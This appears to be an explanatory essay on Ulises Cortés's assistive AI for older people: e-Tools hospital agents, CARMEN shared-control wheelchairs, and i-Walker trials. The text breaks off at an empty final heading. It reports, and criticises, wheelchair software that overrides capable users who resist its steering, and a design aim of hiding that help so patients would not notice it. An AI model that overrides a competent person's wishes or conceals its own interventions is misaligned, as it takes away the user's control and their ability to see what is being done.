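# Ulises Cortés on the ethics of AI and assistive technology in elderly care

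## Cortés and the first design for a hospital, 2003 to 2006

Ulises Cortés is a professor of artificial intelligence at the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) in Barcelona. He received his doctorate there in 1984 and has worked since then on knowledge representation and software agents, according to the biographical notes in *Assistive technologies for the new generation of senior citizens* (Cortés, Barrué and colleagues, 2010). He came to the care of older people as a computer scientist. Cortés (2010) began his talk *Inteligencia Artificial en el Ámbito de la E-salud* by saying that he was not a doctor but a university professor who coordinated European projects on computing in medicine, and that he might be wrong.

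The doctors, geriatrician Roberta Annicchiarico and neurologist Carlo Caltagirone, worked at the Fondazione Santa Lucia, a hospital in Rome for neurological and motor rehabilitation. The two groups' first joint statement was a position paper, *E-Tools for the disabled and for the new generation of senior citizens* (Cortés, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2002). It offered "exploratory ideas" for devices that would increase people's autonomy in daily life.

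*An e-organization for e-Tools*, by Cortés, Barrué and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the early design. The paper is undated, but it cites a 2004 statute of the hospital, and Vázquez Salceda's list of his own works, *Publications*, places it at a European workshop on multi-agent systems in Barcelona in December 2004. The design is intended for people with Parkinson's disease, dementia, or the after-effects of a stroke or an accident. Each person has a different combination of symptoms, such as a staggering gait, losing words, or forgetting the way to a room. Some have mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or reasoning greater than in normal ageing but short of dementia. At Santa Lucia, staff train such patients in the activities of daily living until they can go home. These are the basic tasks, such as walking, washing and taking medicine, that clinicians use to measure independence.

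Cortés proposed using agents to help older people. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, pursues goals and acts on its own for a person or an institution. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange information and divide tasks. The design places these agents within ambient intelligence, meaning a home or hospital with sensors and software that respond to the people in it. Cortés had already applied agents to a medical problem. From 2000, he and Javier Vázquez-Salceda, a co-author of the e-Tools papers, published on Carrel, a multi-agent system for distributing human tissues among hospitals for transplantation. The software had to comply with the strict laws on transplantation, and this concern with rules carried over into the work for older people.

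### A wheelchair and the agents around it

The name e-Tools stands for "Embedded Tools". Cortés, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2003) wanted to embed intelligent devices in homes and other facilities to help patients and caregivers. The central device was a robotic platform for people who use an ordinary wheelchair. A person with a tremor or spastic arms may steer an electric wheelchair too inaccurately to get through a narrow door, and some people cannot use their hands at all. A patient's abilities also change during an illness, and sometimes improve. A chair for this group therefore had to adjust how much it helped to each person's current abilities.

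The 2004 design has three levels connected by a wireless network. The bottom level consists of physical devices, including cameras, wall sensors, monitors, handheld computers and the wheelchairs. The middle level consists of controllers that must react immediately, so that a wheelchair avoids an obstacle without waiting for instructions. At the top level, the agents combine the controllers' reports, decide which information matters and to whom, and reason about the place's laws and protocols. Small transmitters called active landmarks, placed at strategic points in the building, send local information to wheelchairs as they pass.

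Each patient has a Patient Agent, which runs on the platform or on a handheld computer. The patient can use it to ask for help, ask for directions, or have the chair drive to a room. It reminds the patient of the day's activities. It is also responsible for the patient's safety, so it checks body readings at regular intervals and reports them to the hospital's agent, sooner if something looks abnormal. Cortés and colleagues do not discuss the fact that the same agent both serves the patient and reports on them.

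Medical Agents run on the computers of doctors and nurses. They receive requests for help, which a caregiver can answer or leave in a queue, and they retrieve a patient's readings and position. They also set up each patient's daily schedule at the start. A separate agent manages the sensor network. It distributes readings to the other agents, tracks the movements of patients and staff, and monitors for smoke, fire and electrical faults. If it classifies a combination of signals as an emergency, the system automatically takes the patients to the nearest safe place.

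The Main Agent represents the hospital. It keeps all the schedules consistent, oversees monitoring, is responsible for protecting personal data, and calculates routes. It calculates them on a graph based on the real plan of one floor at Santa Lucia. Rooms and stretches of corridor are nodes, and the passages between them are edges. Each edge has a weight, which is higher for doors and narrow places. A*, a standard search algorithm, finds the path with the lowest total weight. A closed door gets a very high weight so that no route will use it. Once the Main Agent has assigned a route to one patient, it raises the weight of those stretches for everyone else until the patient arrives, which keeps chairs from jamming a corridor. Dangerous and restricted areas are left out of the graph, so no route can pass through them.

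Much of this was still on paper. By 2004 the group had built the mobile platform and the software on which the agents would run, but not the agents for low-level navigation and the sensor network. The integration at Santa Lucia was also still to come. The rules that follow are therefore evidence of what the designers thought a hospital machine should respect, but not of how patients fared under them.

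### Permission, logging and emergencies

In this field, a norm is a rule stating what an agent must, may or must not do. The group wrote its norms using HARMONIA, a method from Vázquez-Salceda's 2003 doctoral thesis that starts from an organisation's statutes and works down to procedures a program can follow. The group started from the *Regolamento Organico* of Santa Lucia, which sets out the hospital's values and objectives and ties it to the Italian health system and Italian law.

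Vázquez-Salceda (2004), in *Normative Agents in Health Care*, explains how to read such rules. An action or a state of affairs can be obligatory, permitted or forbidden, sometimes only under a certain condition or before or after another event. He also assumes that agents can break norms. A designer with full control over a program can prevent the unwanted act, but otherwise somebody has to detect the violation and respond with a sanction, by which he means the actions that punish the offender and return the system to an acceptable state.

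In the formulas below, `O` marks an obligation and `P` a permission, and the letters after the underscore name the party concerned. The system is `sl`, the patient is `p`, the patient's agent is `pa` and a caregiver's agent is `ma`. `<` and `>` mean "before" and "after". The formulas omit the paper's numbering of individual patients and caregivers.

The first rule concerns movement. When a patient, or the agent on the patient's behalf, wants to go to place `x`, the system must check for permission before it sends a route:

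`O_sl( check(sl, P_pa go(pa, x)) < send(sl, pa, Plan) )`

This rule controls only the route. The patient may also steer the chair by hand along the suggested points, and nothing in the formula prevents a turn down the wrong corridor. Cortés and colleagues intend that a patient without permission to change floors be unable to use the stairs or lifts, so another part of the system must provide a physical barrier, which they do not specify.

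Personal data come next. If a caregiver asks for a patient's temperature, general status or location, the system must record the request:

`O_sl( register(sl, log, personaldatarequest(status, ma, pa)) )`

In the accompanying prose, the system first verifies that the caregiver's agent has permission, a step the formula omits. Taken literally, the formula also has the system record every request, whereas in the prose it records a transaction only if it decides to deliver the data. The difference matters for catching curious employees, because refused requests show that someone tried to look at data they should not see. The formula is closer than the prose to the standard described in *Protección de datos médicos e Internet*, an April 2001 report by Cortés, Vázquez-Salceda and López-Navidad, which listed a register of unauthorised attempts, successful or not, among the security measures that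 Spanish law required.

The rules change in an emergency. Once the system recognises that a patient is involved in one, it must give a caregiver's agent the patient's clinical history (`HC`) when that agent asks for it, and it makes no entry in the audit file:

`If Context = Emergency: O_sl( inform(sl, access(ma, HC(p))) )`

In exchange, the caregiver's agent comes under a duty to declare the access when the emergency is over:

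`O_ma( declareaccess(ma, HC(p)) > Emergency = NIL )`

The idea is sensible, and most people would want a doctor to read their allergies first and do the paperwork later. But the obligation to declare access has a start time and no deadline, so an agent that has not yet done so is never strictly in breach. Vázquez-Salceda's notation could have prevented this. It allows deadlines, and one of his transplant examples obliges the allocator to assign a heart within six hours of its extraction. It also allows rules that oblige one party to enforce another's obligation, but the emergency norm uses neither feature. Since the system makes no entry of its own, the audit file would also contain no record of the access to show that a declaration was missing.

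The delay has no obvious benefit, since a computer can log access as it opens a file, without harm to the patient. The authors may have been copying ward practice, where staff fill in forms after the crisis, but they give no reason. Their 2001 report describes an emergency exception to *consent*, under which health data may pass to those who need them urgently. It lists recording access as a separate duty and mentions no emergency exception to it.

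One of the norms for requesting help is odd. The patient's software agent has the goal of getting help when it wants help for the patient and believes that the patient needs it and that nobody is attending. When the patient calls in person, the formula attributes the wish to the patient but still attributes both beliefs to the agent. Read literally, this means a patient's cry for help would count only if the agent also believed that help was needed. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes patients calling for help whenever they need it, but a programmer could implement it as written.

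### A nurse asks where a patient is

If a nurse cannot find a patient who is due for exercises, she can ask her Medical Agent where he is. The system checks whether her agent has permission to access his location. If so, it returns his position and can add where he is heading, since the Main Agent has probably planned his route. It records the transaction in the audit file. The system does not notify the patient, and the rules do not require anyone to ask whether he objects.

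If the same patient collapses and his agent automatically calls for help, the system releases his clinical history to a nurse at once, without a log entry, and her agent must declare the access afterwards. She also needs to know where he is, but the emergency exception covers only the clinical history. A request for his location still requires a permission check and a log entry. This causes no difficulty for a nurse on his own ward, but if the closest nurse is from the next ward, she could receive his full clinical history without being permitted to learn which room he is in.

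Nobody would design it this way on purpose, and a few words would fix the rule. The automatic evacuation of patients already assumes that the system will use their locations freely in a crisis. Still, the case shows that the authors treated clinical history as the sensitive information and gave much less thought to location, the data their system would produce most.

### What the patient may decide

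Cortés and colleagues distinguish activities that patients may change, such as social engagements, from those they may not, such as taking medicine and staying out of forbidden or dangerous areas. Within these limits, a patient can choose a destination and change her mind, steer for herself, and add, alter or delete entries in her schedule. If she declines an optional appointment, her agent reminds her later that it is still pending, unless she deletes the entry.

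The paper is vaguer about what happens when she refuses something compulsory. The Patient Agent is supposed to "augment the likelihood" that she will do it, which suggests persistent reminders and certainly not physical force. A locked diary entry is a mild form of compulsion. But a hospital patient can normally refuse a medicine, and a competent refusal differs from forgetting. The design has no way to record the difference, so the agent would register both as an activity not done.

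The paper has no norm for who decides which activities are compulsory. The clearest hint is that the Medical Agents set up each patient's activities, along with any constraints and preferences about when and how to carry them out. So in practice the clinical staff decide, under the hospital's protocols, and the Main Agent keeps the resulting timetable. Hospitals usually work this way, and it may be the only workable arrangement for a person with serious memory loss. But the users range from people with slight limitations to people with considerable impairment, and the arrangement is a problem for those without serious memory loss, because the rules give them no way to contest a classification and don't require staff to loosen it as they recover.

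Permission to move raises a similar question. In the formula, the permission belongs to the patient's agent, a program whose identity the system ties to its owner. The menu on the screen lists only the rooms she is allowed to enter, which spares a confused patient repeated refusals. But a lucid patient may never discover that somebody has restricted her, so she may never ask for the reason.

The 2004 paper also states two aims that weigh against all this. The Patient Agent must keep the user from becoming "overly reliant on the system", and the tools should not override a person's remaining abilities when she can manage a situation alone. In a rehabilitation hospital these aims are clinical as well as ethical, since a patient whom the chair always carries gets no practice in moving. Yet the paper also proposes that the agents control navigation most of the time, to spare the user tedious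 decisions. Some of those decisions are part of the therapy for someone relearning how to find the dining room. The interface can offer more or less assistance according to ability, but the paper does not say how the system would measure ability or when it would hold back. By 2010 Cortés and colleagues were writing that too much help might be as undesirable as too little, and they were working on machines in which person and motor share the work, including a robotic walker called the i-Walker.

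### Whose consent?

None of the nine numbered formulas represents the patient's consent to being located or monitored. The design assigns permissions to agents seeking access to a place or to information. The patient, whose readings and movements are recorded, appears only as the subject of the data.

Cortés and colleagues had partly answered this in their 2001 report, which examines Spanish law and the 1995 European directive on data protection (Directive 95/46, since replaced by the General Data Protection Regulation). Handling personal data generally required consent, but health care was an exception. Spanish law let hospitals collect and process information about the patients they treated, and the directive allowed processing that was necessary for prevention, diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services, provided that whoever did it was bound by professional secrecy or an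 equivalent duty. They conclude that the organisations must decide who may see patients' data and in which cases. The e-Tools norms put that conclusion into code. The 2004 paper cites the directive only once in its argument, as the reason for keeping a log.

This reading of the law covers a good deal. A hospital that measures a stroke patient's pulse is clearly providing care, and few would expect it to ask for consent again before each measurement. Continuous location tracking is less clear. It may well be necessary to treat a patient with dementia who wanders, but it may only be convenient for the staff when a patient has a tremor and a sound memory, and the design tracks both in the same way. The exception is weaker still outside the medical team, because the e-Tools interfaces were to serve relatives as well as doctors and nurses, and relatives have no duty of professional secrecy. The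 paper does not specify what relatives would see, but under the law as the paper describes it, showing them a patient's medical data would ordinarily require the patient's consent.

The 2001 report also contains material for a better rule. It describes the patient's right to know that a file exists, to inspect and correct it, and in some cases to object even where the law does not require consent. It distinguishes privacy, an individual's wish to limit who has information about them, from confidentiality, the conditions under which others share that information. By these definitions, the 2004 norms protect confidentiality. They specify which staff may view information and what record each viewing must leave, but they do not take the patient's own wishes into account, although the report calls privacy a right that individuals cannot give up. Only months before the Barcelona workshop, Vázquez-Salceda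 had listed more control for patients over their own records among the benefits that agents could bring. It would have been easy to write a norm requiring the system to check whether the patient has objected before it sends their location when there is no emergency.

The hospital setting made the omission easier to miss. A patient at Santa Lucia has already accepted admission, a ward, a timetable and nurses who look in at night, so a sensor in the corridor adds little. But Cortés, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2004), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, an article for Italian doctors, planned the platform for home care as well as for skilled-care facilities. Two years later Barrué, Cortés and colleagues (2006), in *e-Tools*, described integrating the agent layer with the robotic platform, and again promised that it would meet the laws, norms and protocols of its setting, "such as a Hospital".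 A private home has no statute from which to derive the norms, and the person under observation usually decides who comes in.

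## SHARE-it and the sharing of control, 2007 to 2010

The group's next project, SHARE-it, focused on the private home and aimed to support people's autonomy with information technology. Cortés coordinated the project, which ran from January 2007 to December 2009 with European Union funding. According to KEMLG, his research group at UPC, the consortium had one large industrial partner, three universities, two research institutes and two health-care institutions. The partners wanted to build add-ons for existing equipment that would let older and disabled people manage alone for longer.

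In their 2010 paper, Cortés and colleagues intend these devices for people with moderate impairment. Someone who walks with a cane and has slight memory lapses does not need them, and someone who is bedridden or cannot understand a simple order needs more care than the devices can provide. The software kept the earlier set of agents, except that a Home Agent replaced the hospital's Main Agent and each vehicle had a new agent.

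*Helping the elderly regain autonomy*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes four vehicles, three of them wheelchairs. Rolland IV, from the DFKI research centre in Bremen, looked like a standard electric wheelchair with laser scanners. Spherik had ball-shaped wheels for tight spaces. Cristina Urdiales's team at the University of Málaga developed CARMEN, which combined the driver's commands with its own. The fourth vehicle was the i-Walker, a rollator (a walking frame on four wheels) to which Cortés and the engineer Antonio Martínez-Velasco added sensors and computer-controlled brakes. They expected it to reach many more older people than a power wheelchair could.

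### Shared autonomy and shared control

In shared control, a person and a machine both contribute to the same movement command. Shared autonomy is Cortés's wider idea that an agent supplements a person's ability to set goals, remember them and carry them out. Cortés and colleagues complained that researchers often confused the two. Some still treat them as synonyms, including Chatzidimitriadis (2023) in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy in Powered Wheelchair Navigation*.

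The 2010 paper explains the difference with two kinds of user. A person with a mainly physical impairment knows where she wants to go but cannot get there. The machine has to detect her intention, and if she can still move well enough, it can share the steering with her. A person with a mainly cognitive impairment may have no clear goal, or may not remember how to reach it. Help with steering is of little use to him if he doesn't know where he wants to go, but an agent can remind him what he "can or should" do at that hour and show him how.

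The second kind of help is much more intrusive. People who set their own goal can notice when the chair is going the wrong way, but a forgetful person has little to check against when an agent supplies part of the goal. The word "should" also implies a judgement about how that person ought to spend the day. In SHARE-it, the agents worked from user profiles and the recommendations of medical staff, so doctors still largely made that judgement, even in the person's own home.

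### The i-Walker's brakes

*The i-Walker* (Annicchiarico, Barrué and colleagues, 2008) describes the walker as "passive, cooperative and submissive", and the 2010 paper repeats the description. It is passive because the user supplies the motion. Sensors in the handles measure how hard each hand pushes, and the computer steers by moderately braking the rear wheels. It is cooperative because the software infers the user's path from those pushes and works out how to avoid obstacles on it. It is submissive because the software monitors whether the user is resisting the steering or braking. If she is, it keeps adjusting the movement until she stops resisting or overrides it by hand.

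Other groups had built walkers that could drive themselves. After discussing safety with medical experts, Cortés and colleagues were "not convinced that a walking assistant should actively move". They do not describe the danger, but a person leaning on a walker could easily fall if it rolled away. A passive walker also moves at the user's pace and gives her a feeling of control.

The walker was not entirely passive. The 2008 version had motors in its rear wheels, although Annicchiarico and colleagues ruled out using them to pull the walker along. A "helping strategy" could reduce the force the user needed to push it by a set percentage. The team also wanted the walker to park itself and come back when called, so that an unsteady person would not have to walk between it and a chair. The rule seems to have been that the walker should not drive itself while someone was leaning on it. Engineers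 still pursue passive designs. *Variable stiffness for shared authority control in robotic walkers* (2026) presents one with motorised front steering for older adults with mild cognitive impairment.

The submissive part has a weakness, because the software treats the end of resistance as agreement, but a frail user may stop pushing because she is tired. A doctor can also set the braking force and prescribe extra resistance as exercise, as physiotherapists often do. Neither paper explains whether the walker should yield when the user resists braking that her doctor has ordered. Annicchiarico and colleagues write that passive robots leave final control "(almost always)" with the user, and prescribed braking may be one of the exceptions.

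### How the wheelchair combines two commands

A power wheelchair cannot be passive in this way, because its motors move it. Most earlier designs switched control between driver and machine. Urdiales, Peula and colleagues, including Cortés, object in *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation* (2011) that with switching, the driver never practises difficult manoeuvres and may not know when she will lose control. In CARMEN, driver and machine both contribute at every moment. *CoNav Chair* (2025) reports that smart wheelchairs still often offer only full autonomy or fully manual control.

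CARMEN's own command comes from a potential field, a method in which the software treats obstacles as if they pushed the chair away and the goal as if it pulled the chair in. The joystick supplies the driver's command. The 2010 paper combines them as follows:

`v_S = η_R · v_R + η_H · v_H`

Here `v` is a velocity, and the software applies the rule once to forward speed and once to turning. The letters `S`, `R` and `H` stand for shared, robot and human. The Greek letter `η` (eta) is the efficiency of a command, a number from 0 to 1 that the software recalculates at each moment:

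`η = (smoothness + directness + safety) / 3`

Smoothness falls as a command turns the chair further from its current heading. Directness falls as the command points further from the next point on the planned route. Safety rises with the angle between the command and the direction of the nearest obstacle. The 2010 formula bases safety only on this angle, although the text describes safety in terms of distance. A separate safeguard layer prevents dangerous moves.

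The result of the printed rule must be divided by the sum of the efficiencies (normalised) to match Cortés and colleagues' statement that the chair will follow the average of the two commands if both perform equally well. As printed, the rule would turn the chair at 20 degrees per second if both commands were for 10 with an efficiency of 1. In another invented example, the machine's command is to turn at 5 degrees per second with an efficiency of 0.9, and the driver's is to turn at 20 with an efficiency of 0.6. The printed rule gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 16.5 degrees per second, and the normalised rule gives 16.5 / 1.5 = 11.

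The printed formula has a stray multiplication dot before `η_H`, so a factor has probably dropped out. The version in Urdiales and colleagues multiplies the driver's term by a weight, `k_H`, and the machine's by `1 − k_H`. They normally set `k_H` to one half, which gives 8.25 in the example. This still gives a true average only when both efficiencies are 1, and otherwise makes the chair slower. Caregivers can advise raising or lowering `k_H`, for instance to 0.75 for a driver in good condition, but the driver has no setting for it.

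The 2010 paper claims that humans are "in control all the time", but in the normalised example the driver wants to turn at 20 degrees per second and gets 11. It would be more accurate to say that she always has some influence.

Urdiales and colleagues chose a simple navigation method over better ones because a very efficient machine would receive most of the weight in steering the chair, which would then behave like an autonomous robot. This protected the driver's share of control, but an engineer who later installed a better navigation program would reduce it, perhaps without intending to.

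### Patients who fought the chair

The team tested CARMEN at Santa Lucia in July 2007, with 30 in-patients according to the 2011 paper and 36 according to *An Adaptive Scheme for Wheelchair Navigation Collaborative Control* (Urdiales, Peula and colleagues, 2008). The average scores are identical on the medical scales that appear in both papers. The hospital's ethics committee approved the experiments, the volunteers signed an agreement, and a medical supervisor and an engineer were always present. The patients averaged 23.5 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory, orientation and arithmetic, which is just under the usual dementia threshold of 24. They drove along a corridor and through a door about 90 centimetres wide.

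All of them completed the routes with shared control. Average scores were 95% for safety, 79% for smoothness and 57% for directness, and Cortés and colleagues report that every in-patient scored above 70% for efficiency overall. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the control rule favours commands that score well on the same three measures. The doctors also did not let patients try the door unassisted, so nobody knows how many could have got through alone. In the corridor, everyone came within a metre of the goal unassisted and drove more efficiently with help.

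Some of the more able patients unexpectedly scored lower than others. The team measured disagreement, the angle between the driver's command and the machine's. Two patients with severe physical disabilities but scores of about 28 on the cognitive test had disagreement scores of 49 and 55, compared with an average of 25. Their directness was only about 45%. According to *carmen abstract*, a summary of the Málaga research, such patients noticed that the chair was not doing what they commanded. Some tried to drive into a wall to prove it, and they often reported that "the wheelchair was not working properly".

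Disagreement was also high among some confused patients, who moved the joystick at random. The team could distinguish them from the able patients who resisted the chair's steering, because it also measured how consistent a driver's commands were in similar situations, and the able patients were consistent. But Urdiales and colleagues note that these measures did not affect how the chair shared control, so it gave a settled preference no more weight than a random movement of equal efficiency. Consistency does not prove that a driver is right. Steering at a wall is dangerous even for someone with a good reason, and Urdiales and colleagues interpret the pattern as systematic error that the machine can correct.

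One of the two patients later cut the corridor-to-room trip from 196 seconds to 54, and disagreement also fell. These figures could mean either that the patient learned to drive better or that the patient learned to stop resisting the chair's control.

### The test house

Casa Agevole is a 60-square-metre house at Santa Lucia without architectural barriers, where the team could monitor everything with sensors. Urdiales García, Fernández-Carmona and colleagues report in *Wheelchair collaborative control for disabled users navigating indoors* that 18 volunteers with different disabilities all completed a complex route there with assistance. The improvement in task performance was statistically significant (p = 0.016).

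*Efficiency based collaborative control modulated by biometrics for wheelchair assisted navigation* (Fernández-Carmona, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues, 2009) describes an 82-year-old woman in the house who scored 3.1 out of 30 on the cognitive test. She drove into the door frame when she steered alone, and again when she and the machine had equal shares of control. On medical advice the team cut her share to 25%, and she got through. An 84-year-old man who scored 19.4, and whom the unfamiliar chair had made anxious, needed the same change. If they were among the 18, as the setting and patient numbers suggest, then "all" includes people whose "assistance" involved a cut in their own share of control, made on medical advice. The paper calls the woman a volunteer, but with a score of 3.1 she is unlikely to have been able to weigh up a research study, so presumably somebody else agreed for her.

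Twenty-one volunteers tried Rolland, CARMEN and the i-Walker in the house in autumn 2009, acting out everyday scenarios that included a medicine reminder. Most of those in the wheelchairs saw immediately that they could not drive in such narrow rooms without help, and they became steadily more confident in CARMEN. Those using the i-Walker found its help with pushing useful. When people with better cognition noticed that the chair was not doing what they expected, they were again reluctant to accept help, even if they needed it.

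Cortés and colleagues give no figures for these tests and say that the complete clinical results "are still under analysis and validation". The study of 18 volunteers appears to be earlier, and no full report on the 21 seems to have followed. The favourable account of autumn 2009 is therefore based on the team's own impressions and the volunteers' comments. Roberta Annicchiarico told CORDIS that the hospital was planning a clinical trial of the i-Walker, which would be a stronger test.

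### Learning a driver's habits

To reduce disagreement, the team tried to make the machine's command more like the driver's own. They used case-based reasoning, a method that solves a new problem by finding the most similar past one. Each case records the positions of the goal and nearby obstacles, along with what the driver did with the joystick. The software averages similar cases into a typical one. In a new situation, it retrieves the closest case and uses that command instead of the potential field's. The control rule then combines the driver's current command with her usual one for similar situations.

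Urdiales and colleagues first tried this on recordings from July 2007. The software reproduced one patient's route of about 11 metres with an average deviation of 7 centimetres. Nine volunteers then tried the learning version in Casa Agevole, and *carmen abstract* reports that the most able of them no longer disagreed with the chair more than the others did. Twelve in-patients tested a further version, which also took account of how well a person had been driving over a longer stretch. It gave less help overall and had the lowest disagreement.

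A chair that learned from bad driving would repeat it, so when a driver's efficiency is too low, the software stores a mixture of her command and the potential field's. For patients with very few remaining skills, the stored cases eventually became the same as the potential field. The chair therefore adapts most to people who already drive roughly as the designers think they should.

Urdiales and colleagues also raised a question of honesty by wanting the machine's driving to be closer to a human's so that patients "would not notice so much that they are receiving assistance". This might spare people embarrassment, and a chair that truly follows a driver's habits gives her more of what she wants. But the able patients had objected to something real, and making it harder to notice did not mean they agreed to it. The team could have told them how the chair shared the steering and asked whether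 they wanted it.

### Who decides what good driving is?

The efficiency formula gives higher scores for turning gently, heading for the goal and keeping away from obstacles. This suits a hospital corridor, but at home a person may want to pass close to a window, or may change her mind halfway to the kitchen. If the software has a planned route, it measures directness against that route. If not, it estimates her target from her recent headings, so it can treat a change of mind as poor driving and give her less control.

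The three measures should not count equally in deciding when to override a capable adult. A collision can injure her or somebody else, which is a good reason to intervene, while a roundabout route mostly just takes her longer. CARMEN already had a mode, used in the unassisted tests, in which the patient steered and the safeguard layer only prevented collisions. Cortés and colleagues could have offered it to able patients who disliked the blended control. It would not have been enough for the woman at the door frame, who needed help to get anywhere, but her case does not justify imposing the same help on someone who understands the choice and refuses it.

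The Málaga team later changed the standard. *carmen abstract* describes a profile based on how patients drove in common situations, because even healthy people rarely achieve the highest efficiency. Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval built assistance on such a profile in *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile*. The profile is a fairer standard than an ideal path, though it still measures one person's choices against other people's.

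A less promising experiment by Fernández-Carmona and colleagues used a driver's pulse as a sign of anxiety and, when it was high, reduced the weight given to her commands to as little as 25%. They tested this with only five healthy people driving a laboratory robot. If a wheelchair worked this way, a patient who became angry because it wasn't following her commands might lose even more control over it.

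### Responsibility and the right amount of help

Cortés and colleagues make one explicit claim about responsibility, which is that an agent's responsibility grows as it intervenes more actively in the user's autonomy. They mean that the agent has a stronger obligation to act safely and soundly. This is a sensible rule for designers. Software that does most of the steering needs more testing than software that displays a map, and software that chooses a person's activities probably needs even more.

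The 2010 paper does not settle who is responsible for an accident. A program cannot compensate an injured patient, so the obligations must fall on people, such as the engineers who wrote the efficiency formula or the doctor who set the driver's weight. Blending the driver's and machine's commands makes responsibility harder to assign. In the worked example, the chair turns at 11 degrees per second, which neither the driver nor the machine commanded. A record of both commands and their weights would help an investigator, but the paper does not turn its claim into norms of the kind the group had written for e-Tools. It also leaves open how the system should act on its own initiative in unexpected events, when the system's responsibility would be greatest.

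The paper ends with the principle that the user should receive assistance according to his or her profile, "not more, not less". The profile covers the user's disability and driving history, and the agents update it as she improves or declines. They would also share what they learn with the agents of people with similar profiles, so information about her driving would leave her home. The paper states that only authorised people and programs will see sensitive data, but does not mention asking her about this sharing.

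A profile of abilities cannot fully determine how much help to give, because people with the same abilities may want different things. Cortés and colleagues warn against disregarding the user's wishes, but the reason they give is to prevent emotional distress. This treats her wishes as one more clinical factor, when a competent adult's refusal should count even if overriding it would not upset her. A user who can drive her wheelchair may also be tired and want it to take her home, but the principle would entitle her to less help than she wants.

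## The i-Walker in clinical trials, 2011 to 2016

Santa Lucia began recruiting for a randomised trial of the i-Walker in March 2012, after the volunteer tests of 2009. Morone, Annicchiarico, Cortés and colleagues reported the results in 2016 in *Overground walking training with the i-Walker, a robotic servo-assistive device, enhances balance*.

As in the 2008 version, the rear-wheel motors add force only while the handles detect a push. They can help on a climb and brake on a descent, but the trial used a third function, which gives more help to the user's weaker side. A stroke often weakens one half of the body, and a patient who pushes harder with the right hand will drift to the left unless the motors compensate.

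Therapists set the amount of help and gradually reduced it, considering the patient's need, safety, ability to steer, and any increase in spasticity (involuntary muscle stiffness). The patient's own preference is not among the listed factors. This omission matters less in a supervised exercise, where the patient can complain to a therapist, than it would at home.

### Four weeks of training after a stroke

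The team screened 160 patients and randomised 44 into two groups. All 44 were within 90 days of a first stroke and able to walk with assistance. One patient dropped out of each group, leaving 42. Everyone had two 40-minute sessions a day, five days a week, for four weeks. In both groups, one daily session covered hand recovery, muscle tone and general ability. In the other session, the i-Walker group trained with the walker under a physiotherapist's supervision, while the control group did conventional walking exercises on parallel bars and on the open floor, with canes, tripods or ordinary walkers where needed. The assessor did not know which group a patient belonged to.

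| Outcome | i-Walker group | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in time to walk 10 metres | 44.8% | 17.7% | < 0.001 |
| Increase in distance walked in six minutes | 109.2% | 32.6% | 0.007 |
| Patients with a clinically important gain in speed | 13 | 5 | 0.006 |
| Share of possible improvement on the Tinetti scale | 68.4% | 48.1% | 0.033 |
| Patients who fell in the next six months | 4 | 9 | 0.143 |

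A patient whose time falls by 44.8% is walking about 81% faster. Morone and colleagues considered a speed gain of at least 0.16 metres per second clinically important. The count of 13 patients against 5 is probably the trial's most useful result, because it shows how many made a clinically important gain.

The percentages for distance are harder to interpret. The i-Walker group's average improvement was 109.2%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary) of 121.6, so some patients probably made very large percentage gains. Such gains are easy to make from a very low starting point. For example, someone who goes from 40 metres to 160 has improved by 300%. Morone and colleagues do not give the average starting times or distances, so readers cannot check whether the i-Walker group began slower, which would inflate its percentages.

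The Tinetti scale scores balance and gait out of 28. After treatment, raw scores on this and the other clinical scales did not differ between the groups. A difference appeared only when the team calculated how much of the possible improvement each patient had achieved:

`effectiveness = (final score − initial score) / (maximum score − initial score) × 100`

A patient who goes from 15 to 24 has gained 9 of a possible 13 points, or 69%. The average starting scores were 15.0 in the i-Walker group and 17.1 in the control group. Applying the average percentages to these scores gives rough final scores of 23.9 and 22.3, so groups with clearly different percentages can still finish less than two points apart. The formula also makes each point gained add more to the percentage for patients who start near the maximum score. The team registered the trial in July 2015, after collecting the data, so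 outsiders cannot check whether it had planned this analysis in advance.

It is also unclear how much the motors contributed. Morone and colleagues acknowledge that the control group might have improved as much with training in more varied settings, although this would have required more work from physiotherapists and might have put patients at risk of falling. A third group using ordinary rollators would have helped separate the effect of the motors from that of walking freely on four wheels. The trial is better evidence for the training programme as a whole than for the robotics.

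### Did the training prevent falls?

Morone and colleagues' data do not establish the conclusion in their abstract that the i-Walker led to "reduced falls in the community". The odds of falling in the i-Walker group were about a third of those in the control group (odds ratio 0.36), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 1.44, so the data are compatible with anything from a 91% reduction in the odds to a 44% increase. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in seven.

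The patients also reported their own falls, and people forget falls or prefer not to mention them. The authors recognise this and attribute the lack of statistical significance to the small number of falls. The published odds ratio fits groups of 20 and 22 patients, but the paper lists 21 in each. With equal groups, the odds ratio would be 0.31 and p about 0.10, which still would not establish a benefit.

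There is some indirect evidence of a benefit. Side-to-side movement, measured by a sensor at the waist, decreased significantly in the i-Walker group but not in the control group, and patients who later fell had been less steady at the end of training. Steadier walking could well prevent falls, but only 13 people fell, which is too few to show that it did.

### Who took part and who agreed

The average ages of the two groups were about 62 and 64, and nobody over 80 could take part. The team also excluded people with other disabling chronic illnesses and those with moderate or severe cognitive decline (a score below 24 on the Mini-Mental State Examination). These limits are reasonable for an early trial, but many people who might use an i-Walker at home are older, have several illnesses and are losing their memory. The trial cannot show whether these people could use it safely among carpets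 and furniture without a physiotherapist. Morone and colleagues leave home use to future research.

Written consent came from "each patient and/or a relative". The paper does not report how many relatives signed, or whether they signed alongside the patient or in the patient's place. Some patients may have needed help only because the stroke had affected their speech or writing hand. The cognitive limit should have meant that most patients could decide for themselves, but the published scores do not fit that limit. If everyone had scored between 24 and 30, the standard deviation could not have been much above 3, yet in the control group it was 5.6. Either some participants scored below the limit or the figure is wrong. If some scored below it, a relative may have decided for them, and it would be important to know whether those participants were willing to take part.

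Consent is hardest for people with serious cognitive decline, and the team largely avoided the problem by excluding them. As a result, a doctor who later offers the walker to such a person cannot use this trial to tell them, or a relative who decides for them, what to expect.

### A larger trial with older people

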